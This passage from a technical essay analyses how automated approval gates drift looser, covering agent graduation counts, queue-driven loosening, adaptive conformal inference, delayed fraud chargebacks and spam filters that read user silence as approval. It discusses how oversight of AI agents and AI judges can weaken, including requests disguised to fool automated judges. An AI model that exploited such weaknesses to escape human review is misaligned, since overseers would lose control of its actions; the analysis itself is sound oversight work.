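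The derivation has other weaknesses, most of which Taneja and Weber acknowledge. An agent's repeated actions on one resource resemble one another, so 149 approvals carry less information than 149 independent trials. The count also measures the failure rate under human review, but graduation removes the reviewer. If the reviewer was catching the bad actions, a clean run partly reflects the reviewer's skill, and Taneja and Weber know of no way to separate that from the agent's reliability using the record alone.

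Failures add up even when the rate per action is low. At 0.5%, an agent that takes 1,000 unattended actions will fail about five times on average, and it has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. Even at 95% confidence, an operator with 100 separate records, all right at the tolerated limit, would wrongly graduate about five on their first run of N actions. That confidence level holds only for a single run fixed in advance, but the agent gets unlimited attempts because the count restarts after each rejection. An agent that fails 3% of the time, above the 2% limit, would still reach 149 in a row after about 3,100 approvals on average.

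The operator could reduce the number of approvals by pooling records from similar resources, or by updating an estimate of the failure rate instead of resetting the count. Taneja and Weber retain the strict reset because it keeps each record separate and lets an auditor check every graduation by counting. Their released software does not yet use the derived thresholds, and it still sets a default threshold of ten for every action that can graduate.

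### Loosening to clear a queue

A queue rule loosens the approval threshold when the backlog of cases waiting for review grows, and stops loosening it when reviewers can keep up. The level where the threshold settles therefore depends on the number of reviewers and submissions, not on harm.

Suppose the company sends every change its gate doesn't approve to human reviewers, who can handle 400 a week. With three bands open, the reviewers receive 700 a week, so the queue grows and the gate loosens until six bands are open. Expected harm from automatic approvals is then 0.63 a week. If programmers start using AI tools and submissions rise by half, to 1,500 a week with the same mix of risks, six open bands leave 600 changes for the reviewers. The rule then has to open eight bands to bring that number under 400, and expected harm from automatic approvals rises to about 3.8 a week.

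The code-maintenance engine that Parimi describes combines a queue rule with tightening after failures, but the two signals come from different kinds of change. The engine tightens the gate after failures in simple changes that it makes on its own, such as version updates. It can relax the gate because of a queue of changes that need a human, such as those that break existing interfaces or alter security-critical login code. A good record on version updates has little bearing on whether a change to login code needs a reviewer. Parimi requires new risk-score weights to prove more accurate on a held-out set of recent changes before the engine uses them. Parimi also calls for a similar evaluation before the engine relaxes a threshold because of a queue, but doesn't state what that evaluation should measure.

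### A step rule with a guarantee

Statisticians have studied the step rule closely in another setting. Conformal prediction is a method that turns a model's single prediction into a set of possible answers, intended to contain the true answer with a chosen frequency. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the size of the set as results come in. Let α be the target share of misses and err_t be 1 if the set misses the truth in round t and 0 otherwise. Their update is

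α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where a higher α_t produces a narrower set and so a riskier prediction. A hit raises α_t by γα and a miss lowers it by γ(1 − α), which makes this a step rule with its resting point at α.

Gibbs and Candès prove that after T rounds the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ),

whatever the data look like. The proof relies on what happens at the extremes. If α_t falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so a miss is impossible and α_t must rise. If α_t goes above 1, the set is empty, so a miss is certain and α_t must fall. Since α_t can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, the upward and downward moves nearly cancel, and they can only do so if the share of misses is close to α.

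For a target miss rate of 10% and Gibbs and Candès's step size of 0.005, the bound after T rounds is 181/T, so it takes 18,100 rounds to guarantee a result within one percentage point of the target. In practice, the rule came close to its target much sooner. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of stock prices. Even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, its hit rate over two-year periods differed from 90% by only about as much as chance would produce. The hit rate of a version that never adjusted its prediction sets strayed far from 90%.

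*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) extends the method from predictions to decisions, such as how close a robot may pass to pedestrians. It proves an upper limit on the average loss, provided that the controller has an "eventually safe" setting. If the controller stays at or below that setting for a fixed number of rounds, the average loss over those rounds is acceptable whatever happens. A gate meets this condition if it can reject everything and rejected cases count as zero loss. There is no matching lower limit, because a gate that approves everything may do no harm if all the submissions are safe.

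The guarantee applies to an average over rounds, so an engineer using the rule for a gate must decide whether a rejected case counts as a round. If it counts as a harmless round, each rejection loosens the gate slightly, and even a gate that rejects everything will gradually open. With a target of 0.04% of all changes, the company's gate would settle in band 6. If only approved changes count, it would stop just inside band 5. Gu and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving their cutoff unchanged whenever the rule does not select a person for treatment. They also never let the cutoff fall below α, and they assume that some people always have a risk below α, so outcomes keep arriving.

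A rule can also meet its long-run target while its threshold never settles. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, point out that with a constant step size the threshold keeps moving after every observation, even when the data follow one unchanging pattern. The bound of 181/T means that the total number of misses can differ from its target by at most 181, however long the rule runs. Over a million rounds with a 10% target, a perfectly chosen fixed threshold would typically be off by about 300 misses through chance alone. To stay within 181, the rule has to compensate for chance, so it becomes riskier after a run of good results even though nothing about the cases has changed.

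Gui and colleagues work out when this problem is avoidable. If the allowed deviation from the target rate shrinks no faster than 1/√T, some method can stay within it on any data and still settle about as well as ordinary conformal prediction when the data are stable. Any tighter limit forces the rule to keep departing from the correct setting. Smaller steps reduce the swings, but as Gibbs and Candès note, they also make the rule slower to react when conditions change.

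### When some outcomes are missing

Gibbs and Candès assume that the learner receives feedback after every round on whether it made an error. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) relaxes the related assumption that the learner always receives the true answer. In this paper, the learner receives the answer only if its prediction set contained that answer, but it always receives feedback on whether the set missed. The paper still obtains a long-run guarantee by treating each possible threshold as an arm in a bandit problem.

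Missing outcomes for rejected cases don't undermine a guarantee about approved cases if the tuner counts only approvals. Missing outcomes for approved cases are a more serious problem. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) extends a guarantee from rounds with known outcomes to rounds without them by assuming that outcomes go missing completely at random. A gate's owner can rarely assume this, because some kinds of harm are harder to notice than others.

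Random checks can replace the assumption. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system whose decisions either go ahead unreviewed or go to an expert who catches every error. They aim to let at most a share α of the system's errors escape review. Their rule sends the expert every low-confidence decision and a random share γ of the rest.

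An error found by a random check represents many that nobody saw, so the rule gives it extra weight. When the target escape rate α is 10% and the random-check rate γ is 5%, such an error tightens the gate by 17 units, while an error among the low-confidence decisions loosens it by 0.1 units. Under this rule, the share of errors that escape differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where η is the step size and n is the expected number of errors the system makes. If η is 0.1 and n is 1,000, the bound is 3 percentage points. Cutting the random checks from 5% to 1% raises the bound to 11 points.

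Gibbs and colleagues also prove that a rule designed to minimize reviews learns more slowly than it would with full information. Halving its worst-case shortfall takes about eight times as many decisions, rather than the usual four times. They tested three versions on human-labelled answers to unsafe requests, using confidence scores from an AI judge. All three came close to the target on a set of 7,040 answers. On another set of 1,361, which included requests disguised to fool automated judges, two of the three let slightly too many errors through.

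*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that the learner never finds out how any of its predictions turned out. In each round it can make a prediction or ask for the true answer, but not both. The method asks at random, in about 10% of rounds if there are 1,000 and 1% if there are a million. It guarantees a limit on how far the expected share of rounds with a correct prediction set can fall below a chosen level, and that limit shrinks at the same rate as the share of rounds in which it asks.

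## Fraud detection, where bad news arrives late or never

A tuner can respond only to harm that somebody reports. A report of a fraudulent card payment may take months to reach the company that approved it, and some reports never arrive. Payment companies have measured these delays, so we can work out how far the delays can loosen an approval threshold.

### From payment to chargeback

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a screening system modelled on one in daily use. The terminal first checks the PIN, the balance and the status of the card. Simple rules written by investigators then block clearly suspicious payments, and all others go through. Soon afterwards, further rules and a machine-learning model compare each payment with the cardholder's usual spending and give it a risk score. Investigators phone the cardholders behind the highest-scoring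 payments and block the card if they find fraud.

The system therefore has two thresholds. The blocking rules decide whether a payment goes through, and the alert cut-off decides whether the card stays in use without a check. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assume that investigators can check 100 cards a day. The size of the team therefore sets the alert cut-off, much as it does under a queue rule, and a rise in fraud doesn't tighten it.

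If a fraudulent payment raises no alert, the cardholder has to notice and dispute it. The bank can then reverse the payment and take the money back from the merchant, which is called a chargeback.

Card issuers discover many frauds within days. In a real system described in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Fraud chargebacks are slower. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long they took to arrive at Ant International, which supports payments for digital wallets, shopping platforms and merchants.

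| Days since the payment | Share of reported fraud chargebacks that had arrived |
|---|---|
| 30 | 64% |
| 60 | 85% |
| 90 | 94% |
| 120 | 99% |

The figures cover payments from April and May 2026 and reports received by late October. They leave out frauds that nobody had reported by then, so they must be lower as shares of all fraud.

### Two streams of labels

The model learns from two streams of labels. Investigators quickly label a small number of payments, all of them suspicious. Labels for all other payments arrive more slowly. The system records a payment as fraudulent if it is disputed, and as genuine if no dispute arrives within a set time, such as a month.

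Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used more than 75 million online payments made by European cardholders between 2013 and 2015 to test how best to combine the streams. About 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent. They retrained the models daily and assumed that slow labels arrive after a week. The table shows the share of alerts that were real frauds in the larger of their two data sets.

| Training labels | Alerts that were frauds |
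|---|---|
| Quick and slow labels in separate models, with the two scores averaged | 77% |
| Quick labels only | 73% |
| Correct labels for every payment of the past week (impossible in practice) | 63% |
| Quick and slow labels pooled in one model | 61% |
| Slow labels only | 57% |

Pooling works badly because the slow labels far outnumber the quick ones. The gap between 63% and 57% roughly shows how much a week's delay lowers performance, since both models learn from all payments but one has older data.

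The quick labels are good for choosing which cards to check next, but they can't show how much fraud the system lets through. About three-quarters of the alerts were frauds, compared with one payment in 400 overall. Reweighting the quick labels to correct this bias reduced the model's precision from 73% to 68%, probably because it gave less weight to the likeliest frauds, from which the model learns the most. The company depends on the slow stream to estimate total fraud.

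Some companies are now cutting back on manual reviews, which give feedback sooner than chargebacks do. PYMNTS's *Raise Cuts Chargebacks 45% and Nearly Ends Manual Fraud Reviews* (2026) reports that Raise, a gift card exchange, used new models to cut manual reviews from as much as 18% of orders to 0.25%. Its chargeback rate also fell, from 0.53% to 0.29%, so the change looks like a success. But with so few reviews, Raise will depend more on chargebacks to find out if the models start to fail.

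Han and colleagues instead reduce the need for labels. They first train a model on 24.5 million unlabelled payment histories to match the earlier part of a history to a summary of what the same customer did next. The model then needs few confirmed frauds. On the digital-wallet business, training it with 76 confirmed frauds gave better results than training the same kind of model from scratch with 732.

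### The arithmetic of label delay

Label delay is the time between an approval and the moment its harm becomes known. Let r be the true share of approved payments that are fraudulent, and F(w) the share of those frauds that the company knows about w days after the payment. If it counts every unreported payment as good, then for payments of age w

measured fraud rate = r × F(w).

With F(30) at 64%, a true fraud rate of 1% looks like 0.64% after 30 days. The error is larger for a report on the past month's payments, because most of them are less than 30 days old. If fraud reports arrive evenly over the first 30 days, the average F is 32% and the measured rate is 0.32%.

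A tuner that loosens the threshold until the measured rate reaches a target τ stops when r × F = τ, so the true rate r is τ/F. When F is 32%, the true rate is about three times the target. The step rule likewise settles at a/(a + b) divided by F.

F is the share of frauds reported within w days. It equals c × G(w), where c is the share of frauds that anyone ever reports and G(w) is the share of those reports that arrive within w days. The table from Ant International gives G. Waiting longer brings G close to 1, but F never rises above c because the remaining frauds are never reported.

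Missing reports also distort risk scores. A model trained on labels from 30-day-old payments, with unreported ones counted as genuine, will learn risks that are about 36% too low. If the gate approves payments with an estimated risk below 1%, it will then approve payments whose true risk is up to about 1.6%. Ant International avoids this problem because it intervenes on the riskiest 0.5% of traffic, and shrinking every score by the same proportion doesn't change the ranking. But if one kind of fraud takes longer to report than another, the model will underestimate its risk more, and even a gate like Ant International's will let more of it through.

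Late labels can make a good detector look inaccurate. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a production case in which flagged accounts were missing from the list of known fraudsters because the list was out of date. Many of those accounts were later banned under new fraud cases. A tuner using the earlier list would have counted these correct flags as false alarms, which would have favored a looser threshold.

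### Waiting, weighting and leaving cases open

If the company approved 10,000 payments 30 days ago and 100 of them were fraudulent, then with F(30) at 64% it has heard about 64 of the frauds. Its estimate of the fraud rate depends on how it treats the other 9,936 payments.

| Treatment of unreported payments | Estimated fraud rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as genuine | 0.64% |
| Leave them out but keep the reported frauds | 100% |
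| Count them as genuine, then divide the result by F(30) | 1% |
| Leave out the whole group until it is 120 days old | No estimate yet, then 0.99% |

The second treatment is an obvious mistake here, but a milder version is easy to make. A company that adds frauds to its training data immediately and genuine payments only after a month will overestimate the risk of recent payments and become too strict. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), an estimate is biased if the arrival of a label depends on the model or on what the label is, and otherwise is only out of date. The arrival of fraud labels does depend on what the label is, because people report frauds but don't write in to confirm genuine payments.

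The simplest correction is to wait for labels to mature, but the evidence is then four months old. Dividing the number of reports so far by F gives an earlier but noisier estimate. Chance alone would typically move the count of 64 reports by about 8, or 12.5 after the division, compared with 10 for a complete count of 100. For payments so recent that F is 2%, each report would represent 50 frauds, and the estimate would be of little use by itself.

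A company can also treat an unreported payment as unknown, which means giving it a probability instead of a label. The chance that it is fraudulent is

r × (1 − F(w)) / (1 − r × F(w)),

or about 0.36% in the example. Across 9,936 payments, this adds up to the 36 missing frauds. The company can take r from older payments, or estimate it together with the rest of the model.

Both weighting and this formula need an accurate F, which the company must estimate from older payments. If customers become slower to complain and F(30) falls from 64% to 50%, dividing by the old figure gives 0.78% instead of 1%. Past reports also contain no information about frauds that nobody reports, so the company can use them to correct for G but not for c.

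Comparing two systems that run side by side is much safer than using either system's chargeback rate to measure total fraud. If customers report each system's missed frauds equally quickly, F cancels out of the ratio. Han and colleagues ran such a comparison and found that their model's chargeback rate by value was 37.7% lower than the previous system's at the same level of intervention.

### What old evidence can show about today

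Even complete labels only describe past payments. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time before labels arrive the "blind period" and proposes monitoring other signals during it. For example, a company can watch whether incoming payments look different from usual, but this can miss fraudsters who change their methods while keeping their payments similar to legitimate ones.

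*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that old labels can't establish the current risk of automatic approval without an assumption about how risk changes. Without one, the fraud rate among today's automatically approved payments could be 0% or 100%, whatever the past outcomes were.

Deng's method makes the assumption explicit. Investigators check a random sample of payments, including some that the gate would approve automatically. Once results arrive, the company allows automatic approval for a range of scores only if

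U + L × A ≤ α.

U is an upper confidence limit on the fraud rate in the sample, A is the average age of the evidence, L is the assumed maximum daily rise in the fraud rate, and α is the highest fraud rate the owners accept. In one example, 6,643 checks with an average age of 15.2 days had found 85 frauds, a rate of 1.28%. U was 1.906% and α was 2%, so the method allowed automatic approval with L set to zero. It would have refused if L were above about 0.006 percentage points a day. The actual fraud rate among that day's approved payments was 1.48%.

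Deng tested the method by simulating checks on public data. On a set of online payments, it automated 84.4% of decisions when L was zero, 53% when L was 1% of the risk limit per day, and 5.4% when L was 2.5%. Longer label delays also reduced automation. On two days of European card payments, with one payment in ten checked, the method could authorise automation 25.4% of the time if labels arrived immediately but 2.9% if they took seven hours.

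The method's reliability depends on the choice of L. In a stress test where the true risk was 5% above the limit, the method wrongly authorised automation in at most about 4% of runs when L was correct. That rate rose to as much as 61% when L was set to half its true value, and to nearly 100% when L was set to zero. Deng found the historical data too sparse to estimate a useful L, so the owners have to choose it by judgement.

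Companies may also struggle to get the random checks done. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues thought that investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, because each check takes time away from more suspicious payments. In Deng's simulations, though, more random checks sometimes reduced the total workload. For the online payments, raising the share checked at random from 5% to 10% cut the share of cases that people reviewed from 27% to 23.2%, because the additional evidence allowed more automation. At 30%, the extra checks raised the workload to 37.6%.

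### The ten bands with one harm in ten reported

Under the monthly clean-run rule, the ten-band company's gate hovered around four or five open bands when the company recorded every harm. If only one harm in ten is ever reported, though promptly, the company sees far fewer of them. With seven bands open, the gate lets through an average of 5.08 harms in four weeks, of which 0.508 are reported. The chance of a month with no reports is e^(−0.508), or 60%.

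| Bands open | True harms a week | Chance of a clean month if every harm is reported | Chance of a clean month if one in ten is reported | Share of months in the long run if one in ten is reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07 | 76% | 97% | Under 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 55% | 94% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 29% | 88% | 4% |
| 6 | 0.63 | 8% | 78% | 17% |
| 7 | 1.27 | 0.6% | 60% | 33% |
| 8 | 2.55 | Under 0.1% | 36% | 31% |
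| 9 | 5.11 | Under 0.1% | 13% | 13% |
| 10 | 10.23 | Under 0.1% | 2% | 2% |

The same tuner now stays around seven or eight bands, where the true harm is about 1.3 to 2.6 a week instead of 0.15 to 0.31. Starting from three bands, it has a 63% chance of opening a seventh after four months. The gate lets through an average of about 2.2 harms a week over all months, ten times as many as with full reporting. The company's records would look nearly the same in both cases, with a reported harm every four or five weeks, because the rule keeps reported harm roughly constant. True harm therefore rises by the same factor as reporting falls.

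Dividing by F doesn't fix this rule, because zero reports divided by 0.1 is still zero. To restore the old resting point, the company would have to lengthen its window from four weeks to 40, which would make the gate adjust ten times more slowly.

Reports that are late but complete make the gate swing between too loose and too tight, rather than leaving it permanently too loose as missing reports do. Suppose that every harm is reported exactly 12 weeks after the approval, and the tuner counts it in the month when the report arrives. For the first four months, all reports concern the period when only three bands were open. There is a one-in-three chance that all four months are clean, in which case the company opens bands 4 to 7 before any harm from band 4 can be reported. Once reports of harm start to arrive, they continue for months after the company begins closing bands, so the tuner may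 tighten too far.

### Looser for some payments, stricter for others

Merchants have good reason to resist strict approval thresholds, because a blocked customer may complain or shop elsewhere. Ant International limits its interventions to 0.5% of traffic because each one creates friction for legitimate users. PYMNTS's *AI Helps Merchants Stop Holiday Fraud Without Losing Good Customers* (2026) reports that retailers are finding that preserving the most legitimate business may be the most profitable approach to fraud.

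A retailer that weighs lost sales against fraud will approve too many orders if it knows its lost sales today but only part of its fraud. Suppose an order earns €10 if it is genuine and costs €90 if it is fraudulent. Approving it pays if the chance of fraud is below 10%. If the retailer estimates that chance from the past month's reports, with F at 32%, it will approve orders with a true risk of up to about 31% and lose money, on average, on those with a risk above 10%.

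The signal is even weaker when someone else bears the loss. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (2025) report that users bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in the European Economic Area in 2024, mainly because scammers tricked them into making the payments. A bank that tuned its approval threshold only on its own losses would miss most of this harm.

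Fraud losses on cards issued in the area rose by 29% that year, to €1.329 billion. The EBA notes that new types of fraud often target payments exempt from strong customer authentication, the legally required extra check on the payer's identity. For remote card payments, providers widely use exemptions based on their own analysis of a payment's risk, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). Losses could have risen even if providers hadn't loosened their exemption criteria, because fraudsters could have learned which payments the existing criteria let through.

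Card networks push merchants to be stricter. Each month, Visa (2025) divides the number of fraud reports and disputes by the number of settled payments, counting only payments made without the card present. In April 2026 it lowered the ratio at which it treats a merchant as excessive from 2.2% to 1.5% in the United States, Canada, the European Union and the Asia-Pacific region. A merchant over the limit can face a fee of $8 for each dispute or reported fraud, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* by the payment company Checkout.com.

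This limit curbs extreme drift but still allows a lot of it. A merchant with a ratio of 0.3% could let it rise fivefold before reaching 1.5%. In those regions, the limit also applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month. A merchant with a ratio of 1.5% would need 100,000 payments a month to reach that number. The ratio is also an average of reported cases, so it can hide a rise in marginal harm.

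False fraud reports make a gate stricter because they raise the measured fraud rate. *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a survey in which false claims made up 4.5% of fraud dollars, roughly double their share a year earlier. If the same share of a company's fraud reports were false, its measured fraud rate would be about 5% too high. This error is small compared with the 36% of chargebacks still missing after a month, but it could grow if false claims keep increasing.

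A burst of fraud reports, real or false, can lead a company to block too many orders of one type. Blocked payments yield no labels, so the company may not correct this unless it lets a few through at random. Meanwhile, slow or missing reports can lead it to approve more and more orders of another type. Both errors could grow while the overall approval rate stays level.

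## Spam filtering, where silence counts as approval and senders adapt

The owners of a mail filter can learn of a mistake within minutes, while a payment company may wait months. But a defrauded cardholder can get money back by complaining, whereas people gain little by reporting an unwanted advertisement, and most just ignore it. The filter's owners therefore have to decide how to interpret the lack of a report. Senders also rewrite their messages once the filter starts to catch them.

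### Buttons that few people press

A mail filter approves a message by putting it in the inbox and usually rejects it by putting it in the spam folder. Recipients can open that folder and recover good messages, so in principle they can report both kinds of error. Microsoft gives Outlook users a button for reporting both and uses the messages they submit to fine-tune its algorithms.

Many Gmail users rarely or never reported spam, according to *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007). Some read their mail in a separate program and never saw Gmail's buttons. Many rarely looked in the spam folder. Google could have sorted that folder by spam score to help users find good mail, but this would also have helped spammers, who regularly send test messages to see whether they get through.

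Users also disagree about which messages are spam, especially newsletters and other bulk mail. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) concludes that even an optimal filter will do badly on such messages if it ignores individual preferences. With a simple model of each user's preferences, a filter caught as much as 40% more spam. So one user's report, or silence, is weak evidence of what another user wants.

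### Two ways to read silence

Suppose a filter delivers 10,000 messages, 200 of them spam, and puts another 10,000 in the spam folder, 50 of them good. Users report 20 of the 200 spam messages and rescue one of the 50 good ones. The filter's apparent error rates depend on how its owners treat the 19,979 messages that users neither reported nor rescued.

| Treatment of silence | Spam in the inbox | Good mail in the spam folder |
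|---|---|---|
| True rates | 2% | 0.5% |
| Silence means the filter was right | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Only explicit reports count | 100% | 100% |

If a filter treats silence as approval, it learns mostly to repeat its own decisions. This makes it too permissive about the kinds of spam it already delivers and too strict about the kinds of good mail it already rejects. If it learns only from explicit reports, its training data consist entirely of its mistakes. Here 20 of the 21 labelled messages are spam, so a model trained on them would probably reject far too much. Taylor and colleagues explain that, to avoid this, Google also had to choose training examples from mail its filter had classified correctly, without labels to show which mail that was.

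If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, careless sampling can label most of its messages as good mail in the training data. Suppose a campaign reaches 1,000 inboxes and 100 people report it. A model that counts the other 900 messages as good will estimate a 10% chance that the next copy is spam. If the filter blocks only messages above 50%, it will deliver that copy too. Further deliveries don't correct the estimate, because still only one recipient in ten reports the spam.

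Google used rules of thumb to choose its training examples, along with methods that learn from a few labelled messages and many unlabelled ones. It also kept a reputation score for each sender. *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007) describes the score as the percentage of a sender's mail that seemed good, based on users' votes and on how the filter had classified the sender's earlier messages. Mail from senders below about 5% went to the spam folder, mail from those above about 80% went to the inbox, and a statistical filter judged the rest. The earlier classifications made up for missing votes, but they also fed the filter's own decisions back into it. If such a system counted every unreported delivery as good, a sender of nothing but spam could keep a 90% score if only one recipient in ten complained.

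According to Yih, Goodman and Hulten (2006), most owners set their filters to reject very little good mail, because users mind losing a good message more than seeing a bad one. This lets more spam into the inbox, where it can be counted as good mail if users don't report it. Yih and colleagues reduced missed spam by as much as 20% with one type of model and 40% with another, at the same low rate of false rejections. They did this by giving good mail more weight in training, or by training a second model on the messages that mattered most at this setting.

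### Learning from a lazy user

Sculley (2007), in *Practical learning from one-sided feedback*, studied what happens when users never check the spam folder. In *Topics in Spam Filtering*, a talk from the same year, Sculley described a "potentially lazy user" who labels only the messages in the inbox. This is the apple-tasting problem, because the filter can learn the true label of a message only if it delivers that message to the inbox.

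One-sided feedback can badly impair simple learners such as the perceptron, which gives each feature of a message a weight and changes the weights only after a mistake. Here, the only mistakes reported to it are spam messages in the inbox, so every correction makes it stricter, which leads to the strictness trap.

Sculley compared three remedies. The first was the standard apple-tasting conversion, which occasionally accepts messages the learner would have rejected. It worked but could request more labels than necessary. The second was an active-learning method, which requests labels mainly for messages whose classification is uncertain. The third, which Sculley found somewhat surprising, was to use margin-based learners unchanged. These also adjust their weights after correct decisions that were close, so a good message that barely reached the inbox makes the filter more lenient, which offsets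 some of the corrections from spam. The second and third remedies could do significantly better than the first, even when one class of message was rare.

Later methods choose more carefully which messages to let through when the filter would otherwise reject them. *Learning noisy linear classifiers via adaptive and selective sampling* proposes a filter that delivers everything it considers good, plus any other message close enough to its threshold. It adjusts how close is close enough as it learns. The user then labels the doubtful messages, but receives some extra spam. Bechavod and Roth also mention a 2021 method by Jiang and colleagues that uses estimates of the model's uncertainty.

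All these methods assume a user who labels what arrives in the inbox, and the users Taylor and colleagues described often didn't.

### Complaint rates at Gmail and Yahoo

Large mail providers still depend heavily on reports from their users. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, reports that a new language model at Gmail blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Gmail's users also reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes during the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. The drop probably reflects better filtering, but reports would also fall if people reported a smaller share of the scams they saw.

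Yahoo also learns from users who never press a button. Clea Moore, a product manager at Yahoo Mail, says in Twilio's *Ask the Expert* that users' behaviour carries much more weight than senders expect. Opening a message or clicking a link counts in its favour, and deleting it unread counts against it. Apple's mail privacy feature inflates the number of apparent opens, so Moore advises senders to look at clicks, purchases and the absence of complaints instead. The absence of complaints is again a form of silence, but here it is only one sign among several.

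Yahoo advises senders to keep their complaint rate below 0.1%, and above 0.3% it may block their messages or send them to the spam folder. Such low limits make sense when most recipients of unwanted mail don't complain. If one in ten did, a complaint rate of 0.3% would mean that 3% of delivered messages were unwanted. Yahoo's *FAQs* also warn that spam votes can damage even an established sender's reputation.

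The rate also depends on which messages the provider counts. Spam Resource's *Yahoo Sender Hub now with Insights* (2025) explains that in 2025 Yahoo began showing senders a complaint rate based only on messages that reached the inbox. If a company sends 10,000 messages, 2,000 reach the inbox, and eight recipients complain, the company might divide by all 10,000 and get 0.08%, which is within Yahoo's advice. Yahoo would divide by the 2,000 and get 0.4%, which is above its enforcement limit. Yahoo's figure is a better measure of the harm done by messages its filter approved, because the other 8,000 had little chance to draw a complaint.

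Even this rate can mislead. Google tells senders that a high spam rate may suddenly drop to zero because Gmail has started sending their mail to spam, so nobody reports it from the inbox. A tuner that treated the zero as an improvement would let the sender back into the inbox, and the complaints would start again. Deliberate false reports can also shift a filter, so *Trusting spam reporters* proposes relying on users whose past reports have proved trustworthy.

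### A fixed threshold with worse mail behind it

A filter can let through more spam even if nobody changes its threshold. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that nearly all learning methods assume that the data don't depend on what the learner does. Spammers break this assumption by altering their messages to get past the filter, so its performance can decline rapidly once it is in use.

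Suppose a filter scores messages from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above 50. Each day 1,000 messages score between 40 and 50, and 20 of them are spam. The filter blocks another 1,000 messages, all spam, that score between 50 and 60. Then a spammer finds a rewording that lowers a message's score by ten points. On the first day, the rewording gets 100 of the 1,000 blocked messages through. Other spammers copy it, and the number doubles each day until all 1,000 get through.

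| Day | Reworded spam delivered | All messages scoring 40 to 50 | Share that is spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 | 100 | 1,100 | 11% |
| 2 | 200 | 1,200 | 18% |
| 3 | 400 | 1,400 | 30% |
| 4 | 800 | 1,800 | 46% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 51% |

Nobody loosened the threshold, so strictly speaking this is not permissive drift. But messages near the threshold have become about 25 times as likely to be spam, and a chart of the threshold would not show the change. If one recipient in ten reports spam, complaints about these messages rise from 0.2% to 5.1%. Complaints still greatly understate how many of the messages are spam, but they show the 25-fold increase accurately as long as people's reporting habits stay the same. A sudden rise in complaints is therefore a better warning sign than their level.

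The owners could lower the threshold to 40 to stop the reworded spam, but that would also block the 980 good messages that score between 40 and 50, unless their senders reworded them too. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) illustrates this problem with a pass mark, where higher scores are better. People with at least 50 points are qualified. If anyone can add up to two points without becoming better qualified, the examiner has to raise the pass mark to 52 to keep out those with 48 or 49. The decisions are then correct, but qualified people with 50 or 51 points have to work to reach 52.

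*Strategic Classification* (2015) models this as a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule, and a player called Contestant then changes its features if passing is worth the effort. Jury should choose the rule that works best after Contestant has responded. That rule may look too strict on the data Jury has now. Finding even an approximately best rule is computationally intractable in general, but the paper shows how to get close for a natural class of cost functions, which measure the effort of changing features. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) places the game within the wider study of predictions that change what they predict.

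Dalvi and colleagues built a spam filter on the same principle, choosing the best rule given the spammer's best response. In their experiments it greatly outperformed a filter trained in the standard way. But the owners of such a filter have to know roughly what spammers can change and how hard each change is, and spam that uses a trick they haven't thought of can still get through.

Keeping the rule secret slows spammers but doesn't stop them. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models a Contestant who can't see the rule and estimates it from examples. Spammers can collect such examples from their test messages. Taylor and colleagues found that the content and source of a determined campaign could change hourly, and Wen describes a second wave of attacks during the holiday season as attackers adjust.

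So the owners have to keep updating the filter. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a group of models that detects when its performance may be declining and retrains itself without manual work. In tests on blog spam, it needed significantly fewer retrainings. Owners can also make the risk score harder to fool. According to TechSpot's *Gmail wants to win the war on junk mail*, Gmail added a model that compares text by how it looks, which helps against deceptively written messages. The model improved spam detection by 38% and cut false rejections by nearly 20%.

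*Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris and Podimata, 2023) studies a learner that sees results only for the applicants it accepts, when applicants may misrepresent themselves to be accepted. If applicants arrive at random from a fixed population, the learner's total extra loss compared with the best fixed rule for honest applicants grows at about the square root of the number of applicants, so the average extra loss per applicant shrinks towards zero. A spam campaign fits this assumption poorly, because spammers choose what to send and when.

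### Gates without spammers

Other gates also treat silence as approval. At Meta, runbooks earn automatic approval through a good record, and a change with an unnoticed flaw counts towards that record. Even without bad intentions, programmers have good reason to write new changes like the ones that passed. A runbook does this by design, because it reuses one stored prompt. If that prompt produces a flaw that the risk score misses, the flaw can spread through many approved changes without any change to the threshold.

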